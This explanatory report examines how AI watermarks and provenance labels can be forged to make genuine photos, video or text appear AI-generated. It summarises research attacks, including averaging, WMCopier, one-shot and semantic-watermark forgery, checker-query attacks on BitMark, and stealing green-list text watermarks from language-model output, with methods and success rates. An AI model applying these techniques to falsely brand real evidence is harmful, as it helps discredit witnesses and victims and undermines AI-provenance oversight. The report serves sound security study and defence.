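# Forged AI watermarks and false provenance as a way to discredit genuine recordings

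## What an AI mark says about a recording, and how a genuine one can come to carry it

Many companies that offer AI image, video and audio generators hide a signal, called a watermark, in whatever the generators produce, so that software called a watermark checker can later recognise the output. Companies introduced watermarks largely because they worried about convincing fakes, but watermarks can also help discredit genuine recordings. A genuine recording is a photograph, video or audio file that somebody captured from a real event and whose content nobody has materially changed. If a checker reports a watermark on one, anyone who finds the recording inconvenient has a technical-looking reason to dismiss it.

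In an invented case, a bystander films a police shooting on her phone and posts the video. It spreads, and two days later someone runs a copy through a public checker, which reports that the file was "made or edited with AI". A screenshot of the result soon reaches more people than the video did. The officer's supporters say the shooting didn't happen as shown, and the officer benefits from what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling true evidence fake once everybody knows that fakes are common. How much the screenshot should count against the video depends on what the checker found, which the words "made or edited with AI" barely specify.

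### Four kinds of check

The term "AI detector" covers at least four kinds of tool, and a company may run several of them behind a single upload button.

The checker in the example looks for a watermark. Google's is called SynthID, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the version for pictures works. One neural network, the encoder, alters the pixels of a finished picture too slightly for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, is trained to detect the alteration even after the picture has been cropped, compressed or recoloured. The encoder needs no information about the generator. Google chose this design so that one mark could serve every model the company has now or builds later. The encoder would therefore work just as well on a photograph. Gowal and colleagues ran their robustness tests on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard research collection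 made up largely of ordinary photographs. A correct positive result therefore shows only that a tool with access to the encoder processed all or part of the file at some time.

With signed provenance, by contrast, a camera, an editing program or an AI tool attaches a record of the file's origin and edits, protected by a digital signature that becomes invalid if someone tampers with the record. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it, and its records are called Content Credentials. A valid record shows that a particular signer vouched for a particular history. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true", since its value as evidence depends on how far one trusts the signer. Older metadata, such as the Exif fields in which cameras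 store dates and settings, is unsigned, and anyone can rewrite it. Software often strips both kinds by accident. The bystander's phone may well have signed her video, but the copy that reached the checker may have no trace of the record.

In fingerprint matching, a company stores a compact numerical summary of each item its generator produces. To check a file later, the company computes the same kind of summary for it and searches the database for a near match. A match is evidence that the system produced the file, or something very like it. Because the search accepts near matches, it can also produce false alarms. Gowal and colleagues found similarity search more prone to these than watermarking. False alarms become more common as the database grows, so the researchers expect a company to keep summaries only for a limited time. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review any match.

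An AI classifier estimates whether content is AI-made from its appearance alone, without a mark, record or database to consult, after learning from examples of both kinds. Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable than watermarks, and add that even a correct classifier would leave open which system the content came from. They develop watermarks, so they have an interest in that ranking, but their second point holds regardless. In practice, the techniques are also combined. When Google added image checks to its Gemini chatbot, Kohli and Richardson (2025) wrote in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would look for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning" in its answer. A user who asks whether a picture is real may therefore get a watermark result and a chatbot's opinion in the same reply.

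All four techniques concern a file's history and don't directly show whether the event in it took place. If actors staged a shooting in front of a camera that signs its footage, the video would pass every check. The bystander's video failed one of the checks even though the event it shows did happen.

### Four routes to an "AI" verdict

A genuine recording may carry an AI watermark because somebody forged it. Forgery, which researchers also call spoofing, means making a checker report a watermark on content that the watermark's owner never marked. Gowal and colleagues list it among an attacker's main aims and say it might be used "to wrongly attribute ownership of a potentially incriminating piece of content". The opposite attack, removal, erases the watermark from AI-made content so that it can pass as real. The difficulty of forgery depends on whether the forger has access to only the checker's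 answers, the encoder and decoder themselves, or pairs of pictures from before and after marking. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and say they concentrated on making the key attacks difficult and expensive. They also expect forgery to matter more, relative to removal, as a company gives outsiders more access to its encoder or decoder.

The video could also carry a watermark that nobody forged. Suppose a local reporter used an AI tool to reduce noise in a dark clip before publishing it, without changing how the shooting looks. If the tool marks what it edits, a checker will accurately report the mark, but the recording is still genuine. Young and colleagues expect less and less media to be "purely authentic" or "purely synthetic". The presence of a mark also doesn't show how much an edit matters. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help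 page for the Gemini app, warns that minor alterations might not carry a detectable watermark. A harmless filter over every frame could therefore be detected, while a small edit that puts an object in someone's hand could go unreported.

The checker may also be wrong. A false positive is a report of "AI" on content that AI did not make. Forgers cause false positives on purpose, but they also occur by accident, when the pattern of pixels in an untouched file happens to resemble a marked one. Classifiers make the same sort of mistake when a real scene happens to resemble a synthetic one.

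Someone can also write a false AI label into a recording's unsigned metadata. Even accurate metadata can mislead if the file's history lists an AI tool among the edits and a platform or reader takes this to mean that AI made the whole recording. Young and colleagues worry that legislation will make these problems worse. California, for example, will require large platforms to detect and show provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications". Exif and similar unsigned formats may qualify, so platforms could display manipulated labels to very large audiences. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for deceptions that make authentic content appear synthetic, or synthetic content authentic, to people who check it. Both forged watermarks and false metadata can be used in such attacks.

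Nobody could tell from the screenshot alone which route the bystander's video took. Comparing the circulating copy with the original file on her phone would narrow the possibilities, though not settle the matter, if she still has the original and is willing to hand it over. If the original is clean and the circulating copy is marked, a person or a program added the mark later, by forgery or by editing. If the original also triggers the checker, the cause could be an accidental false positive or an AI edit that the phone's own software applied when it saved the clip.

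### How a watermark checker decides

A decoder does not see a watermark the way a person sees a logo. It computes a score for each file, higher when the file looks more like the marked ones it learned from, and the checker compares the score with a threshold. Files above the threshold count as marked. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked content that ends up above it:

false-positive rate = P(score > threshold, given that the file is unmarked)

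Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the checker miss more files that really are marked. Gowal and colleagues set every system's threshold so that, on average, 0.1 percent of unmarked images would be wrongly reported as marked, even after severe alteration. At that setting SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partners, recognised 99.98 percent of marked images across thirty kinds of everyday alteration applied at random strength, and 99.72 percent with each alteration at its most severe. They used the 0.1 percent rate to compare systems on equal terms, and it is not the measured error rate of the public checker. A checker with that rate would wrongly flag about a thousand in a million unmarked files.

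The threshold has to come from somewhere. Earlier researchers often derived it from assumptions about how a decoder's outputs behave on unmarked images, and those assumptions turned out to be misleading at very low error rates. Gowal and colleagues prefer to compare each new file with a large reference set of images that they know to be unmarked. If the set holds n images, and m of them score at least as high as the new file, they compute

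p = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

If the set holds 9,999 unmarked images and 4 score as high as the bystander's video, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A checker that tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.001 would report a watermark, because so few unmarked files score this high. If 30 had scored as high, p would be 0.0031 and the checker would not report one. A second comparison, against a reference set of marked images, shows whether the score would be unusually low for a marked file. When the two comparisons do not clearly show whether the file is marked, the checker can abstain. This lets the operator keep both false positives and missed watermarks low, but leaves more files undecided.

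The guarantee behind that calculation covers files that resemble the reference set, which nobody has manipulated to raise their score. Forgers do manipulate files this way, so a low false-positive rate makes an accidental match unlikely but gives almost no information about forgery. Gowal and colleagues treat resistance to deliberate manipulation as a separate problem, which they call "largely unsolved" in its general form, and they aim for protection against attackers with limited access and computing power. The rate doesn't cover AI edits either, because it applies to unmarked files and these edits leave a real watermark. Someone who defends the screenshot by saying that the checker errs only once in a thousand times has addressed only one of the four routes.

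In the Gemini app, Google tells users that a detected watermark means that "all or part" of an image or video "was created or edited by Google's AI models". For video, Gemini also names the portions in which it found the mark, though Google cautions that the mark may not run through the whole of a portion. If Gemini finds no watermark, users are told that the file "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", though another company's system may have made it. That claim is too strong, since Google acknowledges on the same page that a watermark may escape detection after many alterations. Google gives two common explanations for an unclear result, "Not enough details to watermark", for very simple or abstract content, and "Likely too small an edit".

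Google's public website uses similar language. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the site's sample result states that the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and warns that the file may have changed since. Descriptions of the tool tend to lose this careful wording. Google's own announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), introduces the site as a way to find out whether content "was created using Google AI or tools from our industry partners", without mentioning editing. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the tool covers both created and edited content, but also states that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. People arguing about a police shooting are even less likely to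 preserve the distinction.

### How common marking is, and who has to do it

In November 2025 Kohli and Richardson wrote that Google had marked over 20 billion items with SynthID since 2023. Constantin reports that by October 2026 the company's figure was more than 180 billion images and videos, along with 240,000 years of audio. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026. Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use it, and Google says support for Apple is coming soon. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public, having previously limited it to selected testers. By then, Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app were handling more than a million requests a day. Some other companies use their own marks, which the site does not read. Meta, for example, runs a separate checker for its images.

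The checkers that read SynthID do not all recognise the same marks. Simons explains that Google's website recognises the watermarks of Google and its partners, while Gemini recognises only Google's, and OpenAI's page recognises only OpenAI's. If the reporter cleaned up the bystander's video with an OpenAI tool, Gemini could find no watermark while Google's website found one, even though both were working as designed.

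Young and colleagues warn that opening a checker to everyone allows "oracle attacks", in which an attacker learns about a watermark from the checker's answers. They advise companies to add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before making a checker public. Google restricts use of its checker by requiring a Google, OpenAI or Apple account on its website and allowing roughly ten image checks a day in the Gemini app. These limits slow an attacker down, but it is unclear how much they help against someone with many accounts.

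Marking is also increasingly a legal duty. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect the output as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that summer, postponed other obligations but kept this date for new systems. Providers whose systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The European Commission has issued guidelines to help providers comply, and there is also a voluntary code of practice on marking (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

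In January 2026, Young and colleagues surveyed the rules in several other jurisdictions. China already required providers to attach symbols to content that AI had generated or edited. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect that month, requires providers to indicate that output comes from generative AI. California's AI Transparency Act, which was still being amended, was due to require, from August 2026, a hidden disclosure in content that AI had generated or altered.

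Most of these rules cover edited material as well as wholly synthetic material. The European duty exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied, which would presumably include noise reduction on a dark video. But providers may still mark exempt material, and one that marks everything its tools process runs no risk of a fine for marking too little. The reporter who cleaned up the bystander's clip could therefore have published a marked copy without knowing it, only because the tool's maker was being careful to obey the law.

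## Laboratory experiments that put AI watermarks on real photographs

A company's own tool put the watermark on the reporter's clip, but a forger has to add one without the company's help. Since 2024, several research teams have done this to still photographs, mostly with watermarking methods published by other researchers. Their success rates range from nearly zero to 100 percent, depending largely on how the watermark works and what the forger starts with.

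### Why a mark can move between pictures

In many watermarking schemes, the checker tests for a signal in a way that depends little on the rest of the picture. The encoder adds this signal by making small changes to the picture's pixels. If those changes are much the same for every picture, anyone who can estimate them can add them to a real photograph, and the checker will detect the signal there as it would in a picture marked by the encoder. *MetaSeal* (2025) describes watermarks of this kind as "content-agnostic" and considers them especially vulnerable to forgery.

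Engineers knew that watermarks could be forged long before AI image generators existed. In 1998 Scott Craver and colleagues showed that a rival could dispute the ownership of a watermarked picture by subtracting his own mark from it and presenting the result as the original. The published picture would then seem to contain the rival's mark as well as the owner's. In 2000 Martin Kutter, Sviatoslav Voloshynovskiy and Alexander Herrigel described the "copy attack", in which a forger estimates the mark in one picture and adds it to another. Both papers came out of work on copyright protection, where a false mark could help someone claim another person's picture, whereas a false AI watermark suggests that a real photograph was generated by AI.

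In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) use "security" to mean resistance to forgery and "robustness" to mean resistance to removal and everyday damage. They conclude that many existing methods withstand only basic distortions. The two aims can conflict, because a checker that accepts damaged marks will also, to some extent, accept imperfect copies.

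Most researchers who study watermark forgery worry that AI companies and their customers might be blamed for harmful pictures they had nothing to do with. *Reject and Report* (2026) also notes that a forger could "discredit an authentic photograph by making it appear AI-generated". To do this, the forger has to add the mark to an existing photograph. Some attacks instead produce a new synthetic picture with somebody else's mark, which may harm the mark's owner but does not affect genuine recordings.

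### How the experiments measure success

Many watermarks carry a hidden message, a string of bits that identifies the generator or the user. The checker reads the bits and counts how many agree with the expected message. An unmarked picture should agree on about half of them by luck. If each bit behaves like a fair coin toss, the chance that an unmarked picture agrees on at least k of n bits is

P(at least k matches) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

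where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. For a 40-bit message, a checker that demands 26 matches has a false-positive rate just under 5 percent. For a 256-bit message, about 60 percent of the bits is enough to bring the rate down to 0.1 percent. A forger can therefore get a good many bits wrong and still pass.

Gowal and colleagues found that assumptions like the coin-toss one are misleading at very low error rates, so a stated rate of one in a million is better read as the strictness of the threshold than as a measured frequency of mistakes. Strictness still matters a great deal when comparing studies. A 97 percent success rate is weaker evidence of an effective attack if the checker has a 5 percent false-positive rate, because that checker would flag one ordinary photograph in twenty anyway.

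For visible damage, researchers usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the typical error in a colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. At 40 decibels the forged copy differs from the original by about 2.5 levels, at 30 by about 8 and at 26 by nearly 13. The decibel figure doesn't show where in the image the errors are. Fine grain of eight levels spread across a street scene may go unnoticed, but the same total error would be noticeable if it were concentrated on a face.

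### Forgers with many marked pictures

Averaging many pictures that carry the same watermark exposes it, because the differing scenes cancel out while the watermark remains. In *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (2024), Pei Yang and colleagues estimated the watermark by subtracting the average of unmarked pictures from the average of many marked ones. The random variation left in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, so averaging a hundred reduces it to about a tenth.

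Later teams have used averaging as a baseline, with very uneven results. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) averaged 100 pictures and transferred the estimated marks to new images. The checkers recovered 100 and 91 percent of the bits for two research schemes, CIN and MBRS, but only 61 and 59 percent for TrustMark and Video Seal, whose marks vary more with the picture. The damage to the images was considerable, at 26.2 decibels. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports that five to ten pictures were enough to recover 80 to 91 percent of the bits of Gaussian Shading, another research scheme.

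A more elaborate attack also works on marks that vary. In *WMCopier*, first released as *DiffForge*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) collected 5,000 watermarked pictures and trained an image generator only on those. Because every picture had the mark, the generator learned to reproduce it as if it were an ordinary feature of images. When the generator lightly reworked a real photograph, it added the mark and kept the scene recognisable. The forger needs no knowledge of the watermark and no access to the encoder or the checker.

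Dong and colleagues tested four open watermarking schemes, DWT-DCT, HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature, on AI-made pictures and on real photographs from three standard collections. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the detectors accepted between 89 and 100 percent of the forged photographs. Across the same schemes, they accepted 11 percent of forgeries made by averaging, not much more than the 5 percent expected from untouched pictures. The 5 percent threshold is lenient, but a stricter one might not have changed much, because the forged photographs matched about 95 percent of the watermark's bits on average. An unmarked picture would match 38 bits out of 40 less than once in a billion tries. The forged photographs measured 31 to 35 decibels for image quality, and the researchers had to add a refinement stage because earlier versions showed small visible flaws.

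Forged marks were more fragile than real ones. In the first version of the study, noise, compression and blur reduced the forgeries' bit accuracy by an average of 7, 8 and 13 percentage points relative to genuine marks. After blurring, the bit accuracy of forged Stable Signature marks on two of the three photograph collections fell almost to the 50 percent expected by chance. A forged copy that passes through several phones and platforms could therefore lose its mark, although a screenshot of an earlier positive result would survive.

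### Forgers with one marked picture

A forger may find it hard to get thousands of pictures with the same hidden message, particularly if a company changes the message by date or by user. Souček and colleagues, who work at Meta and ETH Zurich, studied what a forger could do with only one. They trained a model to rate clean images above copies with artificial blemishes. The model also responds to a watermark as a blemish, so the forger can use it to clean a marked picture. The difference between the marked and cleaned versions is an estimate of the watermark, which the forger can add to another picture.

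The researchers copied watermarks from 100 pictures onto 100 others, all from a large research collection of photographs. At 31.3 decibels, the detectors recovered 100 percent of the bits for CIN, 83 percent for MBRS, 83 percent for Video Seal and 61 percent for TrustMark. The study reports detection rates only as curves, not at a single threshold, so these figures don't translate directly into a pass or a fail. The chance of a accidental match also depends on the length of the message, which differs between systems. MBRS uses 256 bits, and 83 percent of them is far more than an unmarked picture would match by chance. Whether 61 percent would pass for TrustMark depends on the threshold its operator chose.

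The researchers trained the model on artificial blemishes, with no real watermarks. A version trained on real watermarks did worse because they were less varied than the blemishes. Keeping a company's encoder secret and its marked output scarce would therefore not stop this kind of attack.

Video Seal's encoder adapts its mark to each picture, which defeats averaging attacks, but its decoder depends little on the picture and accepts a mark taken from elsewhere. TrustMark's encoder and decoder both depend heavily on the picture, which Souček and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for its resistance to forgery. Several of them had also helped build Video Seal, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

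The attack can smooth away natural texture in water, trees, grass and clouds, and stronger forgeries do more damage. Most of these studies treat visible damage as a drawback for the forger, which makes sense if the forger wants to pass the picture off as a company's normal output. It matters less to someone who wants a real photograph dismissed, because the damage might itself look like evidence of AI. Smeared foliage in a photograph of a riot in a park could have that effect.

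### Forgers with a similar public model

"Semantic" watermarks are added before an image is generated, whereas the schemes discussed so far mostly hide their signal in the pixels. A diffusion model, the most common type of image generator, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A semantic watermark puts a pattern in the starting noise, where it influences details such as the arrangement of objects. To check a picture, the company runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern. It can do this with any image, including a photograph that never started as noise.

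In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum found that an unrelated public model was often enough to imitate a mark. The designers had assumed that only someone with the company's own model could estimate a picture's starting noise well enough to do this. The researchers used an older public model to estimate the starting noise of one marked picture, then slightly altered an ordinary photograph until its estimated noise resembled that of the marked picture. To illustrate the threat, they show a mark moving from an AI picture of a diving cat to a photograph of the moon landing.

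The experiments used 100 pairs of watermarked images and natural photographs to test two semantic watermarking schemes, Gaussian Shading and Tree-Ring, each with four image generators. Against Gaussian Shading, the strongest version of the attack succeeded on 95 to 100 percent of the photographs, at a nominal false-positive rate of one in a million. Gaussian Shading can also encode a user's identity. In the same proportion of cases, the detector picked out, from a pool of 100,000 users, the innocent user whose image had supplied the watermark, so a real photograph could be falsely labeled AI-generated and attributed to a specific person.

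Tree-Ring was harder to forge, even at a far more lenient false-positive rate of 1 percent. The attack succeeded on 99 to 100 percent of photographs for two generators, 84 percent for a third and 28 percent for FLUX.1, whose architecture differs most from the public model's. Müller and colleagues attribute the drop to that difference and to Tree-Ring's weaker signal, and argue that even 28 percent is enough to discredit the method. That is a fair judgment of the watermark, but at that rate a forger who needed to mark one particular photograph would usually fail, and would not know whether the attempt had worked without access to a checker.

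The damage to the images measured about 30 decibels. In small images, the processing alone noticeably degraded faces and lettering, though the researchers also demonstrated a variant that preserved them. Independent tests broadly support the result. *Beyond Detection* reports that the Bochum attack recovered 99.7 percent of Gaussian Shading's bits, and *SemBind* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes the Bochum attacks as substantially more powerful than averaging.

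*Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster attack called Plug-and-Plant. It also begins with one marked picture and a public model. It then uses publicly available image-restoration software, made to sharpen old or blurry pictures, to redraw the photograph from the stolen starting noise. A forgery took 4 to 29 seconds on a data-centre processor, compared with about 20 minutes for the Bochum attack on the same machine.

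The team used six restoration models and three sets of 90 to 100 real photographs, one of them of faces. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, forged Gaussian Shading marks passed in 99 to 100 percent of cases when the marked picture came from the generator SDXL, and in 69 to 100 percent when it came from FLUX.1, depending on the restoration model. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, forged Tree-Ring marks passed in 65 to 100 percent of cases with SDXL and 2 to 13 percent with FLUX.1. The last result is close to failure, since about 1 percent of unmarked photographs would pass anyway.

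Zhu and colleagues also reran the Bochum attack for comparison. Their version passed the Gaussian Shading checker for FLUX.1 every time, compared with the 66 percent that Müller and colleagues reported for the same amount of processing. The two tests used different photographs, and Zhu and colleagues set the false-positive rate at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, so each forgery rate needs to be quoted with its false-positive rate.

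Plug-and-Plant's pictures often look sharper than the Bochum ones, but they can be further from the original, with PSNR values from about 18 to 28 decibels. The restoration models invent plausible detail as they redraw the picture. The versions that forged the mark most reliably generally produced the worst-looking images, while those that produced attractive images lost some of the mark. If the software has redrawn a face or the object in someone's hand in a contested recording, the copy is partly AI-made rather than a genuine recording with a false mark on it, and the case for the original has to rest on an earlier copy.

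Some newer semantic watermarks use fresh pseudorandom noise for every picture, so an outsider can't tell marked pictures from unmarked ones and can't extract a common pattern by averaging. These watermarks can be forged too. According to *Reject and Report*, the detector for one such "undetectable" watermark accepted up to 46 percent of forgeries in one test. Those forgeries were new synthetic pictures, so the figure doesn't measure how often forgery works on existing photographs.

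### Forgers with access to the checker

A forger with a working copy of the watermark checker may not need a watermarked picture. The forger can instead calculate small pixel changes that push a real photograph's score over the checker's threshold, which *MetaSeal* treats as a separate class of attack. The altered photograph can look identical to the original. A public checking website returns only results, but a forger can still use it to test altered photographs and keep the ones that pass.

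The most recent of the studies shows how much this can help. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, turned to generators that build a picture from a sequence of small discrete choices, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. Their watermarks tilt those choices, and the checker counts how many fall the favoured way. If T choices are visible and chance alone would favour a fraction g of them, the checker computes

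p = P(X ≥ N), where X follows a binomial distribution with T trials and probability g

and N is the number of favoured choices it found. A very small p means that the tilt is unlikely to be luck.

The watermark from one of these schemes, BitMark, could be forged on authentic photographs from COCO, a standard research collection. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an attack that adjusted each photograph towards a watermarked picture succeeded 59 percent of the time on average when the forger used encoders unrelated to the checker's. The best of those encoders succeeded 88 percent of the time. Three versions of a second attack, which added a faint regular pattern to each photograph, succeeded 72, 79 and 91 percent of the time. Image quality fell as the success rate rose, from 37.5 decibels for the first version to 29.8 for the third.

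Müller and colleagues label these "black-box" results, meaning that the forger lacked the checker's encoder but could see its answers. In the first attack, the forger queried the checker repeatedly for each photograph and kept the best attempt. In the second, the forger needed trial runs to choose a pattern, but could then mark any number of photographs without further queries. The 59 to 91 percent range therefore applies to a forger who can query a checker at some stage, and is not a reliable estimate for one who can't.

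Forgery failed against three other schemes, IndexMark, WMAR and ClusterMark, unless the forger had the exact encoder that the checker used, and sometimes even then. With unrelated encoders, the median forgery had a p-value between 0.10 and 0.16, but needed one below 0.01 to succeed. These three watermarks were easy to erase, however, while BitMark, the most exposed to forgery in this small group, was extremely hard to erase.

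BitMark's purpose makes the weakness harder to repair. It was designed to help developers keep AI-made pictures out of training data, including pictures from models trained on marked images. Pictures from those models carry only a faint trace of the mark, so the detection threshold has to be low, and real photographs with forged marks then pass as well. Müller and colleagues point out that photographers might welcome this, because they could mark their own pictures to keep AI companies from training on them, a practice the researchers call "watermark mimicry". A photographer who did this might regret it if a picture later became evidence, because the genuine photograph would carry a false AI mark.

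The results on real photographs compare as follows. A higher PSNR means less damage.

| Study | What the forger has | Watermark | Success on photographs | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 2025 | 5,000 marked pictures | Four open schemes | 89–100% at 5% false positives | 31–35 dB |
| Souček and colleagues, 2025 | One marked picture | CIN, MBRS, TrustMark, Video Seal | 61–100% of bits recovered | 31 dB |
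| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | One marked picture, a public model | Gaussian Shading | 95–100% at 0.0001% | 30 dB |
| | | Tree-Ring | 28–100% at 1% | 30 dB |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | One marked picture, public models | Gaussian Shading | 61–100% at 0.1% | 18–28 dB |
| | | Tree-Ring | 2–100% at 1% | 18–28 dB |
| Müller and colleagues, 2026 | The checker's answers during preparation | BitMark | 59–91% at 1% | 30–38 dB |

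### From research schemes to commercial ones

Every watermark in the table is a research scheme that the teams could run themselves. They could generate as many marked pictures as they liked, set the threshold and count successes over hundreds of attempts. In 2026 Müller and colleagues left out several schemes because they couldn't obtain the code. Success against the tested schemes shows that a design can fail, but not that a closed commercial system with a different design has failed.

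It is hard to judge from these experiments how easily SynthID's mark could be forged. SynthID adds its mark to a finished picture, so the attacks on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, which work through the starting noise, do not directly apply to it. The most similar schemes in these experiments are those that Souček and colleagues attacked, and the copied marks ranged from perfect to marginal. Outsiders could not easily have tested SynthID when most of this work appeared, because its checker was not yet public. The measurements that Gowal and colleagues published came from SynthID-O rather than the system that marks Google's own output.

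Dong and colleagues assume that the watermark stays the same while the forger collects pictures, but a company could change its keys or messages during that time. It might also check a marked photograph against stored fingerprints of its generator's images and find that the generator never produced it. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) assumes that a large provider couldn't store the original generative data for every image, though fingerprints would take less space.

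The published rates also don't cover full-size photographs. The Bochum team worked with images 512 pixels square, and some of the schemes that Dong and colleagues attacked used smaller ones. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 46 times as many pixels as a 512-pixel square. A forger could shrink the photograph first, and people do share small copies.

The one commercial test among these studies shows that secrecy by itself is weak protection. In the first version of their work, Dong and colleagues forged the watermark of Titan, Amazon's image generator, on 300 photographs and submitted them to Amazon's own checker. The checker attributed 97 to 100 percent of them to Titan, depending on the photograph collection, with average confidence close to the highest of three levels. The forged copies measured 29 to 31 decibels in image fidelity. Even simple averaging produced a false attribution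 28 to 42 percent of the time, though it damaged the photographs much more.

The researchers reported the problem to Amazon and worked with its staff on a fix. Amazon announced that on 28 March 2025 it had released an update that "improves the watermark detection robustness" of Titan and a newer generator, Nova Canvas, without reducing the checker's accuracy. The 97 to 100 percent figure describes the checker before the update. Amazon's statement includes no figures for forged photographs, so it is unclear how well the fix works.

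## Watermark stealing in text, and forgery tests on audio and video

Researchers have tested watermark forgery about as thoroughly on text as on photographs, but much less on audio and video, which matter more in disputes about recordings. Still, the text experiments show most clearly how a company's published output can reveal its secret watermarking rule.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the scheme that many later researchers have adapted or attacked. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) and often has several good candidates for the next one. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous word to sort the whole vocabulary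 into a "green" list and a "red" list, so "swift" might be green after "a" and red after "the". The software then makes the green words somewhat more likely, but the text still reads as ordinary prose.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. If a text has T words, G of them green, and each green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the checker computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

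which measures how far the count exceeds what luck would produce. Take a passage of 100 words, with half the vocabulary green each time. Someone who knows nothing about the lists would use about 50 green words. If the passage contains 75, then

z = (75 − 50) / √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 25 / 5 = 5

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a z-score threshold of 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed. About one in 3.5 million would score 5 or more by chance. The score depends heavily on the length of the text. Eight green words out of ten is a higher proportion than 75 out of 100, but it gives a z of only 1.9, compared with 5 for the longer text.

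These odds assume that each word is chosen independently. A person who repeats a phrase that happens to end in a green word would raise the count, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase once. The mark is also weak where the model has little choice, as after "Barack", where the next word is almost certainly "Obama".

Google's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead. As *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes it, the model draws a set of candidate words and pairs them off. A secret scoring function picks the winner of each pair, and another function does the same in the next round, until one word is left. The checker recomputes the scores for the words in a text and averages them. As with green lists, a secret rule favours some words over others, and a forger can try to learn which. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), Anthropic has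 announced that models it released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text.

### Stealing the rule

The key stays secret, but it affects every marked answer. Suppose that "quick" and "swift" follow "a" equally often in ordinary English, but a chatbot writes "a swift" twice as often as "a quick". In one answer, the difference could easily be chance, but over thousands of answers that becomes unlikely. Someone who counts enough word pairs this way can build a rough copy of the green lists. Researchers call this watermark stealing. The thief never learns the key, only which words it tends to make more likely, and can then steer a different language model towards those words.

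In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev of ETH Zurich automated the process. Their attacker knew the watermark's design but not its key, and could query the watermarked model but not its detector. They collected 30,000 watermarked responses, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and found that about 10,000 worked nearly as well. They ran the watermarked models themselves because they knew of no company watermarking text at the time.

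They counted a forgery as successful only if it passed a checker with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and GPT-4 rated the writing as good. Across five versions of the green-list idea, between 54 and 97 percent of the forgeries succeeded. The average was over 80 percent for the version that earlier researchers had recommended as the most promising and thought safe from forgery. The hardest version to forge combined the three previous words to choose its lists. Three-word combinations are far more numerous than single words, so a thief sees each one less often. But using three words also makes the mark easier to erase, because changing one word disturbs the lists for the next three.

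Most of these forgeries were new texts, which could embarrass the model's owner but would not discredit anything genuine. In a test closer to discrediting a genuine text, Jovanović and colleagues had a paraphrasing program rewrite existing unmarked texts with the stolen mark, and succeeded at least 74 percent of the time. The paraphrasing changed the wording, however. If somebody did this to a whistleblower's letter, anyone who held the original could point to the differences, whereas a photograph with a forged mark may look the same as the original.

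### Later attacks and re-tests

Other teams have had much less success with the ETH method. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) re-ran it for comparison and got 4 to 28 percent of forgeries past a checker with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got 0 to 1 percent past a more lenient checker in four runs of 100 texts each. The re-tests used newer models and different watermark settings, which may account for much of the gap. The strength of the watermark probably matters too, since members of the ETH team strengthened one "to ensure high spoofing rates" in a follow-up experiment. The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a forger could expect with other models and settings.

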